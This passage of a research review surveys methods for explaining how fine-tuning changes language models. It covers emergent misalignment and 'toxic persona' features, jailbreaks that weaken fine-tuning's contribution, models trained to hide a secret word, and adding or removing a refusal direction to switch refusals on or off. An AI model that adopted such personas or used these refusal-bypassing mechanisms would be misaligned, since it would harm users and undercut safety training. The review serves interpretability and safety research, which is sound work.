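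Other recent work confirms that whether a feature counts as shared or exclusive depends heavily on the tool. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) concludes that the standard objective overestimates what two models share when their activations differ a lot. Some features had vectors pointing in opposite directions in the two models but still counted as shared, because Δ compares only the vectors' lengths. *SharedSAE* (2026) describes a single dictionary for four language models. All four used most of its features about equally, whereas in the comparison dictionaries one model typically used a feature far more than another did.

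### Readable traces of narrow training

Finding out what a narrowly trained model learned may not require a crosscoder. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) studied 33 test models of the same four kinds. They ran each model and its base on 10,000 ordinary web texts unrelated to the fine-tuning. At each of the first five tokens, they subtracted the base model's middle-layer activation from the fine-tuned model's and averaged the difference over all the texts.

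They interpreted these average differences in two ways. First, they inserted the difference into a model's activations and looked at which tokens it made likely. For the model trained on number sequences, these included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". Second, they added the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answered unrelated prompts, which made its answers resemble the fine-tuning data. For example, a model trained on risky financial advice began recommending high-growth stocks when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist.

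Minder, Slocum and colleagues tested how informative the traces are by giving them to an agent based on GPT-5, which had to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning. With the traces and five test prompts, the agent identified at least the broad purpose for 91 per cent of the models. Without the traces, the best agent did so for 39 per cent, even with 50 prompts. The agent with the traces was less successful at identifying details, scoring 4 or more out of 5 for only 30 per cent of the models.

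A model trained on cake recipes can carry traces of cake even when it reads an unrelated web page. Minder, Slocum and colleagues suggest that this happens because the model has overfitted. Every training document concerns the same subject, so the model can lower its error by constantly shifting its activations towards that subject, much like the constant shift that LoRA adapters add. To test this, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activation along the trace direction with the base model's. All three models became worse at predicting the fine-tuning data, and two became better at predicting ordinary text. The third, a small Gemma model, was sensitive to replacements in general, so its result on ordinary text is hard to interpret.

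If overfitting causes the traces, more varied training data should weaken them, and it did. Adding 4,000 ordinary web texts to 40,000 fine-tuning documents weakened them considerably. With equal amounts of each, no agent averaged more than 2 out of 5. However, the added texts also made the models absorb the invented facts less thoroughly, most noticeably Llama 3.2 1B. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left few traces or none.

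Results from narrow test models may therefore not carry over to models trained on broad data. This applies to the Delta-Crosscoder's ten-out-of-ten result too, since its test models were of the same kinds. BatchTopK's failures show that these models were not easy for every crosscoder, but a method that works when the whole dataset is about cakes could still miss one harmful behavior among thousands of ordinary ones.

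### Persona features in emergent misalignment

Narrow training can also have broad effects. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, to write insecure computer code, and it began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) produced the same effect by training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. A model trained on incorrect car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

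*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* looked for the cause of the misalignment with an SAE trained on text from GPT-4o's pretraining data. Of the SAE's 2.1 million features, the researchers picked the 1,000 whose activation rose most on 44 test prompts after fine-tuning. They then steered the original model with each feature, adding the feature's vector to the model's activations, and kept the ten that most strongly caused misaligned answers. Subtracting these ten vectors made the misaligned models behave better.

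The most effective was a "toxic persona" feature. In pretraining text, it activates most strongly on the speech of morally dubious characters, and in chats it activates on prompts that try to give the model an unrestrained personality. Several of the other nine features relate to sarcasm. Wang and colleagues propose that the model learned many such characters in pretraining. In their account, adopting a character who gives bad advice makes the model more likely to produce the bad answers in the fine-tuning data, so training strengthens that character, including its other habits.

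Two further experiments fit this account. Emergent misalignment was about as strong in a version of GPT-4o without safety training, so fine-tuning can't have caused it just by undoing safety training. It also appeared in reasoning models after reinforcement learning, which gave them only a score for each wrong answer and no examples to copy. Those scores would hardly be enough to create a villainous persona from nothing, but they could strengthen one the model already had.

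In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis on four open chat models. They fine-tuned each model on harmful advice and compared it with a copy trained on good advice from the same field, to cancel out changes due to the subject alone. Features for sarcasm, manipulation and evading restrictions had become stronger, and those for refusing and being an assistant had become weaker. Steering one feature in Gemma 3 27B made 62 per cent of the answers misaligned, compared with at most 35 per cent after fine-tuning on harmful advice.

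As with the toxic neurons in preference training, such a large effect doesn't show how much of the fine-tuned model's behaviour the feature explains. Vetter and colleagues found no correlation between how much fine-tuning had strengthened a feature and how well steering with it worked. In Gemma 2 and Qwen, the feature that caused the most misalignment in the well-behaved model did not consistently correct the misaligned models. Other features did better, and subtracting one of them cut misalignment in Gemma 2 to about 1 per cent, which is much better evidence that the misaligned model relies on that feature.

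The claim that these features already existed also needs some care, because both studies used SAEs made before the fine-tuning, which can only find old features. The Delta-Crosscoder also found a toxic persona feature in models trained on harmful advice, but its design counts the feature as a product of fine-tuning because most of its dictionary is reserved for differences between the base and fine-tuned models. The best evidence for an earlier origin is that the SAE feature already responded to villains and sarcasm in ordinary text. Latent scaling could show whether the base model also had the feature that the Delta-Crosscoder found.

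Even if the persona existed before fine-tuning, it may not account for everything the model does. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) points out that the persona account doesn't predict how coherent the resulting persona will be. Wang and colleagues found that models trained on different bad advice misbehaved in different ways, and that no single feature reproduced any model's pattern of misbehavior.

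### From persona features to web documents

If pretraining created the persona features, it may be possible to find the documents responsible. Vetter and colleagues took 23 features that had caused misalignment and ranked a million web documents by how strongly they activated each feature. The top documents included stories about villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and sarcastic opinion pieces. Fine-tuning a model on the 1,000 documents that most activated a given feature strengthened that feature in 21 of the 23 cases.

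Vetter and colleagues then tested whether such documents cause the misbehaviour. For three of the features, they turned highly ranked documents into training examples. In one version, a language model wrote a question for each document, and the answer was the human-written text with web clutter removed. In another, a language model used the document only as inspiration for a new question and answer. They also made synthetic examples from random documents. The table gives the share of misaligned answers at one learning rate, with 1,000 examples in the first three rows and 5,400 in the last.

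| Fine-tuning data | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written documents linked to the feature | 2.3% | 4.6% |
| Synthetic examples based on those documents | 6.3% | 10.4% |
| Synthetic examples based on random documents | 3.8% | 4.0% |
| Harmful advice (range over three fields) | 16.7–27.5% | 25.4–35.0% |

Synthetic examples based on the documents caused more misalignment than those based on random documents, so the content matters. But the human-written text did not reliably cause misalignment. Vetter and colleagues don't yet know whether the synthetic examples work because they look like an assistant's answers or because a language model phrased them. They suggest that fine-tuning may attach an existing persona to the assistant's role. If so, the documents would supply the persona but not attach it to the role, as in the ruler example.

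The negative result is weaker than it looks in the table. After training on the human-written documents, 73 per cent of Gemma 2's answers and 32 per cent of Gemma 3's were incoherent, and incoherent answers could not count as misaligned. Gemma 3 was more coherent when trained at a tenth of the learning rate, but its answers were then misaligned about as often with human-written examples (2.5 per cent) as with synthetic ones (2.1 per cent). Wang and colleagues had also seen slight misalignment, along with slight incoherence, after brief training on harmless human-written data. Human-written text may therefore cause the effect under other conditions.

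Still, these results don't support an explanation such as "the model threatens people because it read stories about villains". The documents activate the feature, but the model didn't necessarily learn it from them. Vetter and colleagues couldn't check whether the four models were pretrained on these documents, because the developers haven't published the pretraining data. A direct test would be to pretrain one model with such documents and another without them, then fine-tune both on the same harmful advice. Vetter and colleagues didn't have the budget for this pretraining.

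## Explaining the difference between a fine-tuned model and its base

Crosscoders and averaged activation differences describe how two models differ across many texts. Explaining a single answer is a separate problem, because fine-tuning can change a model a great deal and still have little effect on its reply to a particular prompt.

### Splitting each layer's output

Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025), in *TuCo*, proposed a score for this, the tuning contribution. It relies on the fact that a transformer layer adds its output to the activation it receives. At each layer l of the fine-tuned model, they take the incoming activation xₗ and also run the corresponding pretrained layer on it. They then split the fine-tuned layer's output into a pretraining component and a fine-tuning component:

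PTCₗ = f_PT(xₗ)

FTCₗ = f_FT(xₗ) − f_PT(xₗ)

The two always add up to what the fine-tuned layer really produced. Nuti and colleagues sum each component over all layers at the last token of the prompt, where the model chooses its next word, and compute

TuCo = ‖Σ FTCₗ‖ / (‖Σ PTCₗ‖ + ‖Σ FTCₗ‖)

Here ‖·‖ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. The score is 0 when the fine-tuning components sum to zero and 1 when the pretraining components do. The calculation requires the weights of both models and takes about as much compute as running a model twice.

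In an invented example, the activation is a single number that starts at 0. The pretrained first layer adds 1, and the fine-tuned first layer adds 2. The second layer, which fine-tuning did not change, adds three times its input. The activation therefore goes from 0 to 2 to 8 in the fine-tuned model. The pretraining components are 1 and 6, the fine-tuning components are 1 and 0, and TuCo is 1/(7 + 1), or 12.5 per cent.

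To check that the fine-tuning component matters for behaviour, Nuti and colleagues multiplied it by a factor between 0.75 and 1.25 in every layer. Increasing it by 25 per cent raised Llama 2 13B's agreement with Christian beliefs by 24 per cent. They also chose factors to reduce each of 23 traits and opinions, which lowered the models' average agreement by 2.8 to 25.2 per cent.

The score also varies with the prompt as expected. TuCo was higher on chats than on ordinary web text, and in eight of nine models it separated the two with an area under the ROC curve of 0.89 to 1.0, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. It fell when the researchers used jailbreaks, such as filling the prompt with examples of harmful answers. In four of six models, TuCo predicted well which prompts got past the model's refusals, with areas of 0.83 to 0.94.

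Nuti and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks succeed partly by weakening the contribution of fine-tuning. The evidence is uneven. In Llama 2 13B, only 1.1 per cent of the prompts succeeded, so its score of 0.87 is based on few successes. They also expected TuCo to be lower for harmful requests in languages with little web text, and in most models it was. In Gemma 7B, however, requests in Japanese scored lower than those in Malayalam or Swahili, although Japanese is far more common on the web. A more direct test would be to amplify the fine-tuning component on a successful jailbreak and see whether the model then refuses.

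### When pretrained layers respond to fine-tuning

The invented example also shows a limit of the method. The base model's activation would have gone from 0 to 1 to 4 on its own, so fine-tuning doubled the final number, yet fine-tuning's score is only 12.5 per cent. The second layer added 6 instead of 3 because fine-tuning had changed its input, but TuCo counts the whole 6 as pretraining.

Nuti and colleagues use a two-layer example to show that TuCo can detect fine-tuning that leaves the final activation unchanged. Each layer of the base model adds a vector h, for a total of 2h. In the fine-tuned model, the first layer adds 2h and the second adds nothing, so the total is the same. The pretraining components are h and 2h, the fine-tuning components are h and −2h, and TuCo is 1/4. But the base model's layers add only 2h when it runs on its own, so a third of the 3h counted as pretraining is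 a response to fine-tuning.

Nuti and colleagues also prove that the two models' final activations must be close if the fine-tuning share is small enough after every layer. But their limit on the distance includes the factor (1 + K)ᴸ, where L is the number of layers and K is how strongly a change in a pretrained layer's input can affect its output. For K = 1 and 32 layers, the factor is about 4.3 billion. Real models are unlikely to come near this worst case, but the proof does not rule out a large effect when TuCo is small.

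Something similar happens in real models. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) trained adapters that make a fine-tuned model report whether fine-tuning has made it safer or riskier. They chose pairs of fine-tuned models that gave opposite reports, ran both on the same input, and copied parts of the layers' outputs from one to the other. In late layers, copying the outputs of the frozen base weights changed the report much more than copying the outputs of the added adapters. The two models had the same base weights and differed only in their fine-tuning, so the base weights' outputs must have differed because their inputs did. TuCo would count the base weights' outputs as pretraining.

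TuCo can also miss fine-tuning effects that cancel out. If fine-tuning adds h in one layer and subtracts it in a later one, the sum is zero, even if h changed what the layers in between computed. The score is best read as the size of what the changed weights added directly. Finding out how different the answer would have been without fine-tuning requires running the base model separately.

### Subtracting one explanation from another

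Examining the fine-tuned model alone can't reveal which of its behaviors are new, so Ciaperoni and colleagues want explanations of the change, based on the earlier model, the later model and the training between them.

In their medical example, "headache" had the highest attribution in the fine-tuned model, but the attribution of "mild" had increased most. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the score of "headache" rises from 0.50 in the base model to 0.55 in the fine-tuned model, while that of "mild" rises from 0.10 to 0.30. "Headache" still has the highest score, but it rose by only 0.05, while "mild" rose by 0.20. An analyst who wants to know why the model now plays down symptoms should look at "mild" first. Its attribution also increased most in all three repetitions of the fine-tuning.

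Ciaperoni and colleagues nevertheless call such differences "primarily correlational", because they don't reveal the mechanism behind the new behaviour. They also don't accept CKA, which compares activation patterns, as causal evidence. CKA showed that the two models differed most at the third-to-last layer, but only copying activations between the models showed that this layer affects the advice. Copying them from the fine-tuned model into the base model, for instance, lowered the base model's rate of urgent-care recommendations by 18.3 percentage points.

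As a placebo, they also fine-tuned a copy of the base model in the same way on correct medical advice. The base model recommended urgent care on 29.0 per cent of 93 urgent prompts. Training on bad advice significantly reduced this rate, by 8.6 to 29.0 points (95 per cent interval), while the placebo's rate did not change significantly. The bad advice, not medical fine-tuning in general, therefore caused the drop. The same check would be useful for the word scores. If "mild" also gained influence in the placebo, its increase would not explain the model's bad advice.

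The comparison with the base model also showed what fine-tuning had weakened. Of the 20 sparse-autoencoder features that changed most, eight had become less active. None of the eight was among the 20 most active features in the fine-tuned model, so an analyst who ranked only that model's features would have missed them.

Ciaperoni and colleagues propose ten standards for explanations of this kind, in four groups:

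| Group | What researchers should do |
|---|---|
| Comparability | Measure both models in the same way; locate the change in particular parts of the model; separate differences that track the new behaviour from those that don't |
| Validity | Check that the result survives reworded prompts and repeated training; use placebos to rule out the general effects of further training |
| Actionability | Make causal claims that an intervention can test; identify something developers can change without much damage elsewhere |
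| Monitoring | Find out when the change began; record the data and settings behind each claim; distinguish correlations from the results of interventions |

An analyst without access to the weights can test prompts and compare answers but can't copy activations, so their causal claims have to be narrower.

If researchers explain each model's own answer, they aren't measuring both models in the same way. Subtracting the attribution scores then mixes a change in how the model processes the prompt with a change in its answer. Scoring the same fixed answer in both models avoids this. Even then, different attributions don't guarantee different decisions, since Gairola and colleagues built two classification layers that gave identical predictions but very different heat maps.

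### Auditing an insider-threat detector

Explanations based on activation differences can look convincing until researchers test them on new cases. Angdembay (2026), in *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?*, audited a detector for employees who misuse their access, for example by copying confidential files. The data are simulated office logs with scripted incidents. Angdembay fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight Qwen model on written records of ordinary workers' days. The detector scores each day by the model's average prediction error on that day's record, so days the model predicts badly look suspicious.

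To find out what fine-tuning had changed, Angdembay subtracted the base model's activations from the fine-tuned model's at every token and trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences. Each feature's score was its average activation on incident days minus its average activation on the days of a comparison group without insiders. The explanation consisted of the five features with the highest scores.

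This choice can favour features that distinguish people instead of days. If one insider with many incident days works in an unusual department, a feature for that department may score highly. In a dataset with five insiders, the five selected features were active on only 14 of the 73 incident days held out from selection, and all 14 belonged to two people. When Angdembay compared each insider with their own normal days and weighted the insiders equally, the selected features were active on 39 of the 73 days. But a single person still supplied 78 to 94 per cent of the contrast used to select the features, and for two of the five insiders the features were less active on incident days than on normal ones.

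Angdembay tested the effect of removing such features on a larger dataset, choosing five features from the incident days of 35 insiders and removing them for 35 others. This raised the model's error in predicting the workers' recorded behaviour by 0.00441 nats per token on incident days (a nat is a unit of log probability), so the model had been using the features to predict behaviour. But a higher error means a more suspicious score. Removing the features therefore made the incident days look more suspicious, which means the features had not been making those days look suspicious.

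The features were also not especially important on incident days. Compared with removing five other commonly active features, removing the selected ones raised the error by 4.60 thousandths less on incident days than on matched normal days. An analyst who told an employee that these features had caused an alert would be wrong, even though the features came from a real difference between the two models and the detector did use them. However, the experiment measured prediction errors, not how many days would have crossed an alert threshold.

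A simpler comparison with the base model showed a larger effect of fine-tuning. Each record begins with a profile that includes the worker's place in the organisation and simulated personality scores. Angdembay replaced this with another worker's profile and left the recorded behaviour unchanged. The fine-tuned model's error on that behaviour rose by 0.154 nats per token, about 35 times the effect of removing the five features, while the base model's error changed by only −0.001. Fine-tuning had therefore made the detector use the worker's profile when assessing behaviour. Whether that is a fault depends on the case, since the same action can be normal in one job and odd in another.

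The audit also found a weakness in removal tests themselves. A good control is an edit that resembles the removal as closely as possible but leaves the selected features in place. "As closely as possible" depends on how much weight each neuron gets, and two standard choices exist. Let θ be the effect of the removal beyond that of the control, and let c list how fast θ changes as the weight on each neuron changes. The smallest reweighting that should erase the effect is then approximately

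r* = 2|θ| / ‖c‖

where ‖c‖ is again a sum of absolute values. In 33 of 34 runs with seven language models, this reweighting was at most 18 per cent of the distance between the two standard choices, and it removed at least 58 per cent of the effect or reversed it. Random reweightings of the same size usually changed little, so an ordinary robustness check would not reveal the problem. Angdembay recommends fixing the weights before seeing any results, which would stop researchers from choosing the control that gives the conclusion they prefer.

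### How the training method changes the attributions

Explanations can also differ between models that have the same base and learned the same task. Shi, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM attribution analysis across different fine-tuning strategies and model scales*, trained a 3-billion-weight Llama model to turn building regulations into Python scripts. They used full fine-tuning, LoRA, and QLoRA, a version of LoRA that stores the frozen weights in 4 bits each to save memory. To score a word, they deleted it from the regulation and measured the change in the log probability of the correct script T:

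φᵢ = log P(T | X) − log P(T | X without word i)

For example, if deleting a word lowers the log probability from −40 to −43, the word scores 3. Since T is the same script for every model, every model's scores are for the same answer. Shi and colleagues compared the models' lists of scores on 79 regulations.

| Models compared | Average cosine similarity of the attributions |
|---|---|
| QLoRA and LoRA | 0.451 |
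| QLoRA and full fine-tuning | 0.288 |
| LoRA and full fine-tuning | 0.293 |

The two LoRA methods were significantly more similar to each other than either was to full fine-tuning. Shi and colleagues also say that full fine-tuning concentrates attribution on fewer words. For a rule about drainage pumps, the fully fine-tuned model put most weight on "pumping capacity" and "rainfall intensity", while the LoRA models spread their scores more widely. Shi and colleagues illustrate this with three regulations, so the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the difference in similarity.

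All three similarities are low, but it isn't clear how much of the disagreement comes from the training method. Two LoRA models trained with different random seeds might also disagree, and their similarity would be the natural baseline. The base model's attributions would help too, because they would show which method had moved furthest from them. Shi and colleagues stress that attribution scores do not measure correctness. Full fine-tuning usually produced scripts closer to the reference, but that doesn't mean the words it relied on were the right ones. (Where researchers plant the evidence themselves, as in the brain-scan benchmark, they can check this.)

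An explanation of a LoRA model may not hold for a fully fine-tuned version, even if both write nearly the same script.

### Explanations in words

Some newer methods describe activations in ordinary language rather than with scores or features. A second model, the verbaliser, receives activations from the model under study and answers questions about them. The verbaliser is often a copy of that model. Patchscopes inserts a single activation into the verbaliser without training it. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains the verbaliser to answer questions about a whole layer's activations.

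*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo et al., 2026) compared both methods with a model that saw the original text but no activations. The questions came from earlier evaluations of verbalisers and covered facts such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport.

| Model | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only, no activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 38% | 64% |
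| Ministral 8B | 61% | 27% | 68% |

A verbaliser that answers "the dollar" when given another model's activations from a text about the United States may be reading that model's knowledge. It may also recognise only that the text concerns the United States and supply the currency itself. Li and colleagues showed that this second route is possible. They reconstructed the input text from the activations, and a model given only the reconstructed text did about as well as LIT on most question types.

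This ambiguity is worse for fine-tuned models because they share most of their knowledge with their base models. A verbaliser made from the base model will answer most questions about a fine-tuned copy correctly without reading anything that fine-tuning changed. Only questions whose answers differ between the two models can show whether the verbaliser reads the fine-tuned model, and those are the questions an analyst needs answered.

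Li and colleagues created such differences by fine-tuning Llama on biographies of invented people. When the attributes matched what a person's name suggests, such as a likely country of origin, LIT identified the right country 72 per cent of the time. When they shuffled the attributes among the people, its accuracy fell to 3 per cent, and its answers fitted the original attributes better than the shuffled ones the target model had learned. When they invented the attributes as well, both methods scored zero on all six questions.

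They then reversed the test by training the verbaliser, but not the target model, on facts about the invented people. The verbaliser still answered correctly 12 to 50 per cent of the time, depending on the method and question, although the target's activations could not have contained those facts. An analyst reading those answers would have wrongly concluded that the target model had learned the facts.

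Other verbalisers can sometimes detect what fine-tuning added. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (*Activation Oracles*, 2025) trained verbalisers on about a million varied examples, using activations only from the original models. They then tested the verbalisers on fine-tuned copies that gave hints about a secret word but never said it. The verbalisers named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. In one case, a verbaliser identified that a model had been fine-tuned on risky financial advice, using only the difference between the base and fine-tuned models' activations on a harmless prompt.

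The secret words were ordinary, such as "moon", and so easier for a verbaliser to produce than invented names. This can't fully explain the better results, because LIT also failed on the shuffled biographies, whose attributes were real. The larger and more varied training set probably helped, since Karvonen and colleagues found that training on more kinds of data usually improved results.

*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) controls more cleanly for answers based on the text alone. It applied verbalisers made for four base models to fine-tuned copies, each hiding the word "moon", "ship" or "snow". The explanations contained the secret word at 14 to 27 per cent of token positions. The user's message was identical for all three copies of a base model, but the verbaliser gave different words, so the information must have come from the activations.

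A verbaliser that can find a secret word may still be unreliable on less clear-cut questions. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that public oracles for Qwen3 often gave answers too vague to be wrong, and made up details when asked to be specific. Many of their apparent successes could have come from paraphrasing the text near the activation.

Training the verbaliser on the fine-tuned model can make it less accurate. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained oracles on activations from Qwen models that were hiding a word. In models trained only to play the guessing game and give hints, an oracle trained on the base model named the word 94 per cent of the time. Oracles trained on a model hiding a different word named it 71 per cent of the time, and oracles trained on a model hiding the same word only 35 per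 cent. Probes could still find the word inside the oracles that failed to name it. Perhaps the oracle learns to ignore a trace that is present throughout its training, because the trace never helps to distinguish one answer from another. The gap was smaller in models trained to refuse questions about the word, which were harder for every oracle.

Researchers can also ask the fine-tuned model itself to describe how it has changed. Yoshida and colleagues collected 213 fine-tuned models published by others and measured how readily each complied with harmful requests, compared with its base. They used the results to train adapters that report on one subject at a time and can answer that nothing has changed. Their own design receives the output of the base weights and the fine-tuning update as separate inputs, while the standard design has no separate access to the update.

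On new models and new subjects, the separated design gave the right direction 56.3 per cent of the time for Qwen3-14B, compared with 47.0 per cent for the standard adapter and 45.0 per cent for a probe. Always giving the most common answer in the training data would have scored 48.4 per cent. For Gemma 3 12B, the separated design scored 51.9 per cent, barely above the 51.0 per cent for a constant answer. On new subjects for models seen in training, the probe did better on average than either adapter. Unlike a probe, the adapters can describe a change in sentences, and a language-model judge rated the separated design's descriptions above the standard adapter's in every comparison. But for judging only whether a model has become less safe, testing the model and its base on harmful requests is still much more reliable than asking the fine-tuned model.

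## Refusal before and after safety training

Developers train chat models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with a crime. Several base models, which have only learned to continue text, already refuse some harmful requests, and their activations differ between harmful and harmless ones. Safety training may therefore have strengthened or connected what pretraining had put in place, rather than creating refusal from nothing.

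### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for the internal signal behind refusals in 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each model and recorded its activations at the tokens between the end of the instruction and the start of the answer. For each layer and token position, they computed

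r = average activation on harmful instructions − average activation on harmless instructions

This gave many candidate directions per model. The researchers kept the one that most affected refusals while changing the model's other behaviour as little as possible.

Adding r to a model's activations made it refuse harmless requests. For example, when asked for three health benefits of yoga, a Gemma model replied that such information could be dangerous. Further interventions showed that refusals of harmful requests depend on the same direction.

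To find out where the direction comes from, Arditi and colleagues ran harmful and harmless instructions through four chat models and their base models, and measured the cosine similarity between each activation and the chat model's r. In both the chat and base models, the similarity was high for harmful instructions and low for harmless ones. They conclude that the representation already exists in the base model and that safety training repurposes it for refusal.

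Like a probe, this comparison shows that the base model's activations contain the information, but not what the model does with it. The average difference also reflects every difference between the two sets of instructions, including their subjects and wording. A base model might represent that a request concerns crime without tending to refuse it.

### Base models that refuse

In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) measured how often base models and their chat versions refuse harmful requests. They gave 100 such requests to three base models (Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B), with each request in a template that ended where an assistant's answer would begin. They counted an answer as a refusal if it opened with a phrase such as "I cannot". On average, the base models refused 48 per cent of the requests and their chat versions refused 90 per cent.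 Both refused about 3 per cent of harmless requests.

The template probably supplies part of this behaviour. A base model predicts what an assistant would say, and one commenter on the post observed that it would probably refuse less often if the character were a henchman. Refusal rates also depend heavily on the model and the prompt. According to a reply to the post, Pythia 12B, an older open model, refused 13 per cent of harmful requests in a plain template. It refused all of them when the prompt first described a helpful and polite assistant, although in many of these answers it only claimed to be unable to help.

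In Qwen and Gemma, the base and chat models seem to use the same refusal signal. When Kissane and colleagues added the chat model's refusal direction to the base model's activations, the base model refused over 88 per cent of harmful requests and began to refuse harmless ones too. The base models' refusals without any intervention also depended on this direction. These results are better evidence of reuse than the cosine similarities because they concern the base model's behaviour.

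LLaMA 1 7B was an exception. It refused about half of the harmful requests, but with short, blunt statements, whereas its chat version, Vicuna, gave long moral explanations. Vicuna's direction could make the base model refuse, but the base model's ordinary refusals did not seem to depend on any single direction. Adding the base model's own direction often produced what Kissane and colleagues call incompetent refusals, which cite a lack of understanding or ability.

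The exception matters because LLaMA 1's web data predate the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 came later, so their pretraining text may have included ChatGPT's refusals. Lawrence Chan commented that Google had filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's pretraining data. He also said that the data for Qwen2, the successor to Qwen 1.5, included instruction examples and text written by earlier Qwen models. If Qwen 1.5's data were similar, its "base" model had in effect already received some chat training indirectly.

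Chatbot transcripts in the pretraining data can't explain every refusal by a base model, since LLaMA 1 and Pythia refuse without them. Kissane and colleagues also credit Qi and colleagues with earlier evidence of refusals by the base version of Llama 2 7B, whose pretraining data end in September 2022. So some tendency to refuse very likely comes from ordinary text. It is less certain that safety training usually builds on the same internal mechanism, because the only two models that show this may have been trained on transcripts. LLaMA 1 is also a weaker model, which might explain the difference just as well. Pretraining two copies of one model, with and without chatbot transcripts, would settle whether the transcripts are responsible.

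### Moving the direction from base to chat

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, tested the opposite transfer, from the base model to the chat model. For comparison, they computed a truthfulness direction in each model from true and false statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France". The two directions were very similar, and the base model's direction changed the chat model's true-or-false verdicts about as well as the chat model's own direction did.

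In Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, the base model's refusal direction had a very low cosine similarity with those of two chat versions. The table gives the share of harmless requests that each chat model refused after Du and colleagues added a direction to its activations.

| Chat model | No direction added | Its own direction | The base model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised training only | 1% | 100% | 85% |
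| Llama 3.1 8B, Meta's chat version | 0% | 100% | 8% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | 3% | 68% | 27% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2% | 75% | 9% |

Du and colleagues conclude that chat training changes the refusal direction, but the first row is an obvious exception and Qwen is a partial one. A separate test measured how much Qwen's ordinary refusals depend on each direction, and the base model's direction mattered nearly as much as the chat model's.

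Du and colleagues suggest that the exception in Llama arose because Meta's preference training reduced a general readiness to refuse. Their comparison can't show this, because Meta did not build its chat version on the supervised model, which other researchers had made separately from the same base. The supervised model's direction made Meta's version refuse 98 per cent of harmless requests. This result is more informative because of the separate training, since it shows that a direction from one chat model worked in another that was trained differently. The two models may have reached a similar solution because they shared a base model, or because their training data was alike.

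Some of the low similarity in Llama may come from how the directions were measured. Du and colleagues chose the best token position for each model, which was the fourth from the end for the base model and the last for Meta's version. The prompt templates also differed. Activations at different tokens differ for many reasons unrelated to safety. This can't be the whole explanation, though, since both of Gemma's directions came from the last token at the same layer.

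An invented example shows how these results can be consistent with the evidence that base models already have the refusal direction, although the two seem to conflict. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, and both the base model and the chat model refuse when the first exceeds 3.5. The second number reflects other differences between the texts, such as their subject. Harmless requests average (0, 0) in both models, while harmful requests average (4, 0) in the chat model and (3, 8) in the base model.

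Along the chat model's direction, (4, 0), harmful requests score an average of 4 in the chat model and 3 in the base model, so the direction appears to be present in both. Adding (4, 0) to a harmless request makes the base model refuse. Adding the base model's direction, (3, 8), does not make the chat model refuse, because 3 is below the threshold. The cosine between the two directions is only 0.35. Individual requests vary around the averages, so the base model would refuse some harmful requests and the chat model would refuse more of them. The only change that affects refusal is the rise from 3 to 4. Real models may not work this way, but finding a different direction after safety training doesn't necessarily mean that the training created a new mechanism.

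### Weight changes that act on unsafe inputs

Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, studied how safety training changes a model's weights. As in the letter-counting experiments, which some of them had also run, they trained small transformers on artificial data. Each input combined a task with the material to apply it to, and its safety depended on the combination, just as designing a bicycle or describing the history of bombs is harmless but designing a bomb is not. The models first learned to carry out the tasks. Safety training then taught them to answer unsafe combinations with a special "null" token.

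The researchers analysed the change ΔW that safety training made to weight matrices in the last two blocks. Its effect on an incoming activation a is

ΔWa = Σᵢ σᵢ(vᵢ · a)uᵢ

where the singular value decomposition of ΔW gives the directions it responds to (vᵢ), the directions it writes to (uᵢ) and their strengths (σᵢ). Unsafe inputs lay much more along the main vᵢ than safe inputs did. For example, if σ is 2 and v · a is 0.9 for an unsafe input and 0.05 for a safe one, the change adds 1.8u to the output for the first and 0.1u for the second. The same weights are in place for both inputs, but they noticeably affect only one.

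After safety training, the uᵢ lay mostly outside the directions that the original matrix could write to, much more so than after further instruction training without a safety goal. As a result, the activations for safe and unsafe inputs formed separate clusters in the later layers. A single direction accounted for about 62 per cent of the variance in the unsafe cluster, compared with 12 per cent in the safe cluster, which fits with one dominant refusal direction. When Jain and colleagues enlarged ΔW beyond its trained size, models trained with the weakest of their three methods refused more reliably and still handled safe inputs well.

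In this account, safety training adds a new output that depends on a distinction between inputs. The analysed layers receive this distinction from earlier layers, so it could have existed before the new output. But safety training also changed the earlier layers, and the experiment doesn't establish how much of the distinction existed before that training. The artificial set-up also makes a new output more likely, because these models had learned only grammatical strings and correct results, whereas a language model's training text already contains many refusals. Jain and colleagues found similar clusters in Llama 2 and Llama 3, but they compared base models with chat models, so the differences include the effects of instruction training. The weight analysis concentrates on the last blocks, so it can't confirm or refute Chopra's report that safety data disturb early layers.

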